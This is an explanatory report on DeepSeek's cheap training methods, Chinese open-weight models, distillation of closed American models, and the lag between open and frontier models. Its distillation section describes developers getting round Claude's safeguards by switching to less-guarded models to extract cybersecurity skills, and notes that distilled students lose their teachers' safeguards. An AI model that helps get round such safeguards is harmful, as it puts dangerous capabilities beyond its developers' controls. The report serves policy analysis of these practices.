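6 × (37 billion) × (14.8 trillion) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training DeepSeek-V3 would have taken 18 times as much compute if the model had used all its weights for every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which does use all its weights, took about 11 times as much compute to train as V3. Yet the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3's base model as the strongest open base model available at the time.

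Other developers had built sparse models before, but they are awkward to train. The scores tend to send most tokens to a few experts, so the chips holding the others sit idle. Developers usually discouraged this with a penalty during training, which made the model slightly worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustable number to each expert's score, lowering it when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused. Still, Epoch AI calculates that the chips did only about 23% of the arithmetic they could have done, largely because data had to travel between experts on different chips.

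V3 also needs far less memory for attention, the part of a language model that relates each new token to earlier ones. Attention normally keeps long lists of numbers in memory for every earlier token. V3 keeps one much shorter compressed list for each and works out the rest when needed. This takes more arithmetic, but the memory saved makes the model cheaper to run on long texts. DeepSeek had already used the technique in V2, in May 2024, when few people outside the field were following DeepSeek's work.

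### Training on questions with checkable answers

DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. Simple programs set the rewards for reasoning by comparing answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones and running the model's code against tests, so nobody had to write out worked solutions for it to copy.

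For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm then measured how much better each was than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the first kind more likely and the second less so. (DeepSeek also rewarded answers for having the right format, which this example ignores.)

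*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an early version trained only in this way, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without having seen examples of either. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples and later added training on ordinary conversation.

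The method needs a good base model. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Epoch AI therefore thinks that building something as good and cheap as V3 was most of the difficulty. But DeepSeek published V3's weights along with its methods, so other developers could skip that part.

### What $5.6 million paid for

The V3 report multiplies the hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The last row of the table adds the figures for R1 from *DeepSeek R1*, an online summary of the research.

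| Part of the work | Hours of chip time | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training V3 to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| Additional training for R1 | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true cost of training. Epoch AI found this implausible because the reported GPU hours fit the model's size and the amount of training text, and were if anything rather high.

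People wrongly compared this figure with whole companies' budgets. The V3 report excludes earlier research and experiments from the figure, and Heim and Huang, two researchers on AI policy, point out that it also leaves out salaries, data and infrastructure. In a study of three AI companies, including the Chinese startups MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI found that final training runs made up less than half of each company's computing for research and development. If DeepSeek was similar, its computing bill for research and development was more than double the published figure.

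DeepSeek also needed the chips. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s for about two months, and reportedly had some 50,000 chips of that generation, worth about $1 billion. At about $20,000 each, the 2,048 chips alone would have cost around $41 million to buy.

Comparing training compute avoids some of these difficulties. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and about 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 estimate is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. If it is roughly right, DeepSeek matched o1 with a tenth of the compute. That is impressive, but a much smaller saving than doing for $6 million what had cost others billions.

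### Was V3 cheaper than anyone should have expected?

The low figure challenged assumptions about what frontier AI requires, as RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) put it, and many people concluded that money was no longer much of a barrier. They had some reason to, since R1 was the first model to match o1 publicly, before any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, as Ball notes in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025).

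The best-known reply, Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published that month, argued that V3 fit an existing trend of falling training costs. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He also estimated that V3 was worse than the best American models, by about as much as a twofold difference in training cost would explain. A model like V3 should then be about eight times cheaper to train than American models from a year earlier. Anthropic had trained its Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper.

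Amodei runs one of DeepSeek's competitors and was arguing for tighter controls on chip sales to China. Outsiders also can't check what Sonnet cost. But Heim and Huang also thought DeepSeek's costs were in line with past trends. They added that companies with more chips could use the same efficiency gains to build stronger models.

DeepSeek was far ahead of the efficiency trend compared with Meta, but roughly on it compared with Anthropic. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B only five months before V3. At Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold progress a year, the compute needed for a model of that quality should have halved in that time, but V3 outperformed Llama with an eleventh of the compute. Meta had probably fallen behind the other American companies in efficiency, although outsiders had no good way to see this. Before R1, people judged what an open developer could do mainly by Llama, which made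 the leaders look harder to catch than they were.

DeepSeek charged $2.20 for a million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. Epoch AI attributes most of the difference to profit margins, with DeepSeek selling at close to cost.

People also disagreed about where DeepSeek's efficiency came from. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that a shortage of chips had pushed Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently. Heim and Huang thought DeepSeek had needed plenty of chips to find its methods by trial and error, and noted that it ran Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s, an earlier Nvidia chip. Both explanations may be true. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave little support to the view that efficiency had made resources unimportant. He estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power for the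 same results, and said, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips."

### More developers and larger models

By December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations, including DeepSeek, that were publishing powerful models. The four model families they compared in detail all included sparse models.

| Developer | Model family | Weights in the largest model (used per token) | Backing and approximate value in late 2025 |
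|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 235 billion (22 billion) | Large technology company, $380 billion |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 671 billion (37 billion) | Hedge fund, perhaps $15 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Investors including Alibaba and Tencent, $4 billion |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | 355 billion (32 billion) | Investors including Alibaba, Tencent and state bodies, $5.6 billion |

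On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, 22 models from five Chinese developers ranked above gpt-oss-120b, the top American open model. This ranking makes the American model look worse than it was, since only three of the 22 scored higher on an index that combines ten tests of ability. Chinese developers were clearly ahead in the number of good open models and in what users liked, but their lead in measured ability was much smaller.

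Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. Z.ai's much smaller GLM-5.3 soon tied with it as the highest-scoring open model on a widely used index. According to a Chinese news report on *GLM-5.3*, the model was so good at cybersecurity that Z.ai spent two extra weeks on safety tests before publishing the weights on 28 August. The licence requires a security review only if a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue, such as a large cloud provider, wants to offer the model to others as a service. Anyone can download the weights without a review.

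In October Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with far more post-training, mostly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. No open model had previously ranked so high relative to closed ones. It was also no longer especially cheap, at half the price of Opus 5.5 and the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available.

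These releases count against another of Amodei's predictions. He had called early 2025 a "crossover point", when several companies could make good reasoning models only because reinforcement learning was new and spending a million dollars on it could improve a model a lot. He expected this to end quickly as the leaders spent hundreds of millions. Nearly two years later, several Chinese companies were still making good reasoning models, though Moonshot was by then spending much more on reinforcement learning than before.

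Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with the material solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. Removing the material therefore prevented about a sixth of the increase since K3. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so anyone could download a model that did better on it than the released K3.1 Pro.

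### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Most of these companies hope to make money indirectly. Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider, and a business that builds on Qwen may well rent Alibaba's computers to run it. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own, so they work with other providers or install models on customers' machines. By March 2025 at least 72 Chinese local government agencies were using their own versions of DeepSeek's models. Open weights also let foreign customers use a Chinese model without sending their data to China. A company short of chips may have another reason to publish its weights, since other firms can then supply the computing that users need.

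Meinhardt and colleagues report that researchers at these companies also see open releases as a way to win credibility abroad. Once one company has succeeded with an open model, its competitors find it harder to charge for a similar one. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, but the company published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, after DeepSeek's success.

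The Chinese government has promoted open-source technology since at least 2017, and in its diplomacy it contrasts this openness with American export restrictions. It has mostly trained engineers, funded research and supported computing infrastructure, rather than paying companies to publish models. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before V3 made it famous.

The releases may not continue. Nobody yet knows whether indirect income can pay for ever larger training runs, and Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was moving towards closed models. DeepSeek loosened its licence terms between V3, which restricted large-scale commercial use, and R1, which had almost no conditions. Z.ai moved the other way, releasing GLM-4.5 under a standard permissive licence but writing its own for GLM-5.3.

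If one company stops publishing its models, users can switch to another's, as they did when Meta closed its best ones. But although a dozen companies decide separately whether to publish, a decision by the Chinese government could affect all the Chinese developers at once and could probably stop most future releases. Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign of such a decision in late 2025, but thought a serious accident or security threat could quickly lead to one. They cited the government's sudden crackdown on technology companies in 2020 and reports that some DeepSeek executives could not travel freely.

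### The American response

Less than two weeks after R1 appeared, Sam Altman said on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed and that the issue was not the company's top priority. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but it kept its best models closed.

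In July 2024, NTIA recommended watching open models for signs of danger. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told agencies to encourage them, on the grounds that American open models could become the standard for business and research around the world. The government's main worry had shifted from misuse of open models to which country's models people would use.

By 2025 many people were using Chinese models. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. That September, 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but Meinhardt and colleagues also found that American companies, from large technology firms to fashionable startups, were widely building on Chinese models. In 2023 many Chinese developers had started from an American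 model, Meta's Llama.

### More entrants, but none of them small

Chinese developers have disproved the strictest version of the entry claim, that only two or three very rich American companies can get near the frontier. Z.ai is better evidence for this than DeepSeek, because DeepSeek reportedly had between a third and half as many chips as a major American developer in early 2025. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the index also used for K3. One index can't establish that the two models were equally good, and Anthropic may have had better models it hadn't released. Z.ai could also draw on what others had discovered, and American companies accuse several Chinese developers of training on outputs from the American companies' models.

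The successful newcomers had thousands of chips or valuations in the billions of dollars, and usually both, so their success doesn't show that anyone can now build such a model. Alibaba and Tencent each invested in both Moonshot and Z.ai, so there are fewer independent decision-makers than model names.

The cheapest way to get a model close to the public frontier was to start from someone else's base model. The training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $300,000, and in January 2025 any competent team could have downloaded V3 and tried something similar. If it worked, the team would have spent about a twentieth of the $5.6 million reported for training V3, but this depended on a richer developer having paid for the base model and published it.

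## How far can distillation make up for a lack of compute?

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so other developers could build on the model. Distillation lets a developer benefit from a richer rival's spending even if the rival publishes nothing, because it requires only the stronger model's output, which a closed developer sells to its customers.

### From probabilities to answers

In the original form of distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's full probability distribution over possible outputs, as Epoch AI explains. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give Canberra a 90% chance of coming next, Sydney 7%, Melbourne 2% and everything else 1%. Training brings the student's probabilities, q, closer to the teacher's, p, by reducing

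loss = −Σ p ln q,

where the sum covers every possible next token. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Finished text contains much less information than the teacher's probabilities for the next word. A student that sees one sentence ending in "Canberra" learns only that Canberra can come next. It would need about 650 of the teacher's completions to learn that Sydney should get 7%, give or take a percentage point.

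The service for a closed model normally returns finished text without the full list of probabilities. Outside developers therefore use a looser method, which most people now also call distillation:

1. The developer collects a large set of questions or tasks.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
3. It discards bad answers, for instance by testing the code.
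4. It fine-tunes its own base model on the rest.

DeepSeek did this with R1 as the teacher, fine-tuning several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples. At about 5,000 tokens each, that is 4 billion tokens. One pass through them with a 32-billion-weight student takes

6 × (32 billion) × (4 billion) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or about a five-thousandth of the compute that went into R1. The data is cheap too. At the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o1's output, 4 billion tokens would cost $240,000, and at R1's price they would cost less than $9,000. Neither sum includes Qwen's pre-training, which Alibaba had already paid for.

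### What a smaller model loses

The table compares R1 with four of its students on AIME, MATH (a collection of mathematics problems), and GPQA Diamond (a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions).

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
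| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH. On GPQA, where guessing among four options gets 25%, it scored only nine points above chance, while R1 scored 46 points above. The largest student does nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1 but scored nine points lower on GPQA. Part of that gap may be because R1 has more room to store knowledge, with 671 billion weights in total.

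These students gained far more than the LLaMA models trained in 2023 to imitate ChatGPT, which mostly picked up its style. Long worked solutions seem to be much better training data than ordinary chatbot answers, at least for mathematics. But Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad range of abilities.

### Inventing, copying or distilling

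Many Chinese and open-model developers have roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute. Epoch AI considered three ways they might make up the difference: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and distilling the leaders' models. Each works only if it helps these developers more than it helps the leaders, because a method that everyone shares leaves the gap unchanged.

A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to invent more efficient methods, as DeepSeek did, and a risky idea that fails costs less when training runs are small. But finding out which ideas work takes many experiments, and the leading developers can run more of them. They can also pay more for researchers. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, around twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for the cost of living. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all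 came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore thinks richer developers probably have the advantage in inventing new methods.

Copying can be quick. A small academic team built something fairly close to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and had little public information to work from. Their version scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and probably used about half the training compute. But a copier still has to work out which details matter and then train a model, while the leader keeps making progress. The leaders can also copy from their poorer rivals, especially those that publish their methods. MiniMax and Z.ai still run so many experiments that copying can't have saved them most of the cost of research.

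Distillation is more one-sided, because the leader has no better model to learn from. It can distil its own large models into cheaper ones, but that doesn't raise the frontier in the same way. Epoch AI estimated the saving from several kinds of evidence:

- To match the distilled Qwen models on GPQA, an ordinary model would need several times as much pre-training compute. To match them on MATH, it would need at least a hundred times as much.
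- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used other techniques as well, so distillation might account for only part of the saving.
- People who compared answers from GPT-5 and the much cheaper GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. OpenAI's mini models do worse on some other tests, especially those that require recalling facts.

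Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, and for a narrow skill by much more. A fourfold reduction would turn a tenfold compute disadvantage into a 2.5-fold one. In the earlier example, where the leader spends $1 billion and a company spends $100 million, the company's lag would fall from about 13 months to about five, provided the leader released its models promptly.

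That is a large gain, though Epoch AI doubted that all three methods together would fully make up for a tenfold gap. It cited the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. Copied solutions mostly show a teacher's work when it is going well, so a student that makes a mistake halfway through a long programming job may never have seen how to recover. Reinforcement learning lets the student practise on its own mistakes, but the developer must build the practice tasks and pay for millions of attempts.

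### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI began complaining privately about DeepSeek soon after R1 appeared. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute testified to the same committee in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

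In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. In June it told US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had collected another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Alibaba did not immediately respond, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave much higher numbers.

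| Developer | Exchanges in the February disclosure | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

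The US government made the same charge. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. His memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026). A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported. In a joint advisory in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named those three and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

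China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day that the accusations were groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, had earlier called Anthropic's accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.

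The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic agrees, but objects that competitors distilled its models without permission, using fraudulent accounts. Hsiao (2026) adds in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. They are borrowing too, but the Chinese developers had published those models for others to use.

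Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic also says that some exchanges had other purposes: Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work, and Alibaba used Claude to help build its training software. Still, even a fraction of these totals would be a lot of training data. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax might have gathered 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. At the same length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 1.5 trillion tokens, including Alibaba's prompts. That is about a tenth as much text as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, and far more than researchers used in the 2023 imitation experiments.

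### Could the Chinese developers manage without it?

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved the resulting models. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers, and only the accused companies can do that.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study by the American think tank SCSP, estimates the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. By its estimate, the gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers made real advances and that benchmark scores can't separate these from the effects of distillation. Even Kratsios accepted in his memo that the copies lack the full capabilities of the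 originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. The security agencies' description of distillation as the core of Chinese strategy is therefore stronger than the public evidence supports.

The best argument that the leading Chinese developers no longer depend on distillation is their use of reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without a better one to imitate. DeepSeek used it for R1-Zero, and Moonshot relied on it to improve Kimi K3.

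But a teacher can help with reinforcement learning too. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for this, and that Z.ai had it write tasks, provide solutions and score training data. The companies also seem to value the help. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. If these accounts are accurate, the developers could probably make strong reasoning models without distillation, but more slowly or at greater expense. In the example above, losing a fourfold saving would put the company eight months further behind the leader, but it would still reach the same level.

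### What withholding a model would achieve

A follower that relies on distillation can't start until it has access to the teacher. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower needs two months to collect answers and train on them. The follower's model arrives in June, five months after the leader's was finished. If the leader waits until October to release, the follower's model arrives in December, and the lag is eleven months. In both cases the releases are two months apart, so someone comparing only release dates would miss the longer lag.

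Anthropic's experience gives some support to this. By September it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it did not offer to the general public. All the campaigns it found targeted models that anyone in the countries it served could buy access to.

Protecting only some of a model's abilities from distillation is harder. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distill cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable before releasing GLM-5.3. Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful, so Z.ai switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which it considered less well guarded. One company's safeguards therefore achieve little if another company sells a comparable model with weaker protection. The student model also doesn't inherit the safeguards of the model it learns from, and Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model's general reasoning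 can help the student with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects.

Developers can make large-scale distillation harder without withholding a model. They can look for patterns of use that resemble data collection, check customers more carefully, warn one another, and show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Showing only a summary also affects honest customers, who may want to know how the model reached an answer. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill, advanced by a House committee in April, that would create a public list of offenders and allow sanctions against them. Sanctions might deter future campaigns, but they can't remove the capabilities a student model has already gained.

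Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip sales, because distilling at scale takes advanced chips. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* also calls on the government to address the connection between distillation and chip sales. But the fine-tuning itself can take very little compute, as the Qwen example showed, so chip restrictions would do more to limit the pre-training before it and the reinforcement learning after it.

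A leader that withholds a model gives up income that could pay for its next training run, and people lose the use of the model. A rival may release a similar model anyway. Followers also keep the answers they have already collected from earlier models, and can go on improving through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that a follower that catches up by distillation can more easily overtake the leader later if it finds a better method or more compute.

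A leader also can't control what happens after a follower catches up and publishes its model's weights. Other developers can then run that model on their own machines and use the original form of distillation, which trains on the full probabilities. The leader receives no requests from them that it could monitor or block.

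## How far behind the frontier are open models now?

As of December 2026, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best model on sale, according to one index. Most other measurements this year put open models two to ten months behind. The estimates differ mostly because people define catching up differently and use different tests.

### Measuring a lag

An open model's lag is the time between the date the frontier first reached its score on some test and the model's own release. Epoch AI publishes a table of scores on its Capabilities Index (ECI) that can be used to calculate this. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. The best models had been at about 150 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so K2.6's lag was 153 days, or five months.

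Small differences in score can change the estimated lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out 13 days before K2.6 and scored 149.9. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 on 7 August 2025, so GLM-5.1's lag was eight months. K2.6 scored less than two points higher, but its lag was three months shorter, because the frontier hardly moved between August and November and then jumped. The scores aren't precise enough to distinguish between these lags. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and the much newer GPT-5.5.

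An open model's lag behind the frontier also differs from how long a leader stays ahead of open models. K2.6 was the first open model in the table to pass GPT-5, which had stayed ahead of open models for more than eight months. Yet K2.6 was only five months behind the frontier.

The lag can't be used to predict when open models will reach today's frontier, because that depends on how fast they improve. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, 7.8 points more than K2.6. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. If open models improved at that rate, they would need nearly seven months to gain 7.8 points, and at half that rate they would need more than a year.

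### The main measurements

Epoch AI has measured the gap in three ways. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds an estimate based on the length of the tasks a model can complete, using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
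|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open models with the frontier | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese models with American ones | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models with the frontier | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | Not stated | 4.4 months |
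| Raschka, December 2026 | Major open releases with the best model on sale | May 2024 to December 2026 | Roughly 2 to 6 months at release |

For its May 2026 figure, Epoch AI identified the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May, then found the last date when the frontier was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. If the open model beat an earlier frontier model in at least 5% of these recalculations, it counted as having caught up. This rule is generous to the open model. When Epoch AI required a higher score instead, the average lag rose from four months to six.

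The average gap in that period was 8 points. The frontier gains 14 points a year, so it takes about seven months to gain that much, which is closer to the stricter estimate. Six months is therefore the better figure if "caught up" means "scored at least as well".

The average lag is seven months for Chinese models but 3.5 months for open ones, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. One reason is that Epoch AI averaged the open-model lag over levels of capability but averaged the Chinese lag over days, which gives long waits more weight. The longest wait was for GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024, 14 months after its release. Another reason is that an American open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, in July 2024. This eliminated the gap between open and closed models until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

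Raschka measured the lag as the number of days from when a model on sale first reached a given score to when an open developer published weights that matched it. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 130 days, and Kimi K3 95 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had published a better open model. Lags measured at release are therefore shorter than averages over every day, which include the time between open releases when the lag grows. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

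Amazon published Ergo, the best American open model, on 1 December. It scored 323 and was 175 days behind the frontier, so American open models were about three months behind Chinese open models.

### The same model, two months behind or eight

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, estimated much longer lags than the developers did. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* calculated lags for the same two models from an Artificial Analysis index.

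| Model | Developer's own tests | Artificial Analysis index | CAISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | About 2 months | 2.2 months | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 2 months or less, for coding only | 3.4 months | About 6 months |

CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance of success is

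p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its reporting scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of success would be about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance.

CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones. But it chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 before seeing the results, and it reproduced some of the scores DeepSeek and Z.ai had published. The disagreement was therefore mostly about which tests to use.

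Many benchmark questions are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. A developer can also build practice tasks that closely resemble a well-known test. Either would raise a model's score without making it equally better at other work. A 2026 analysis posted on an online forum tried to measure this effect across 17 benchmarks. For each score threshold, such as 40% correct, it measured the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open model passing it. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions.

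Some of that difference may come from how the tests are run. People who run private tests often access Chinese models through an outside hosting company so that the developer doesn't see the questions, and a model does worse if the host configures it badly. Some developers of closed models have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. However, CAISI ran the open models on its own servers and still found a large gap on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

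| Test | Are the tasks public? | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 98.6% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | Yes | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 41.7% | 78.0% |

The secrecy of test tasks can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.2 was also far behind on CTF-Archive, whose tasks are public. Both tests with large gaps are hard. On the mathematics test, both models got nearly everything right, so the test could hardly have shown a difference between them. Easy public tests make open models look closer to the frontier, partly because of leaks and tuning and partly because the best models already score near the maximum.

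### Different kinds of work

Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* calculated the lag separately on 18 benchmarks. The lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two in coding but had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks, and the average had stayed just under five months. On the date in the title, the best open model was three months behind the frontier by Raschka's measure.

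Coding is a relatively easy area for open models to keep up in, because there is plenty of public code to learn from and a program can check the answers. Nathan Lambert, who helps build open models at the research institute Ai2, expects them to stay close in coding. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he bets that the Artificial Analysis index has become somewhat unrepresentative of the frontier, and he warns that an average can hide a very bad result on one test. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 further behind than most general measurements would suggest.

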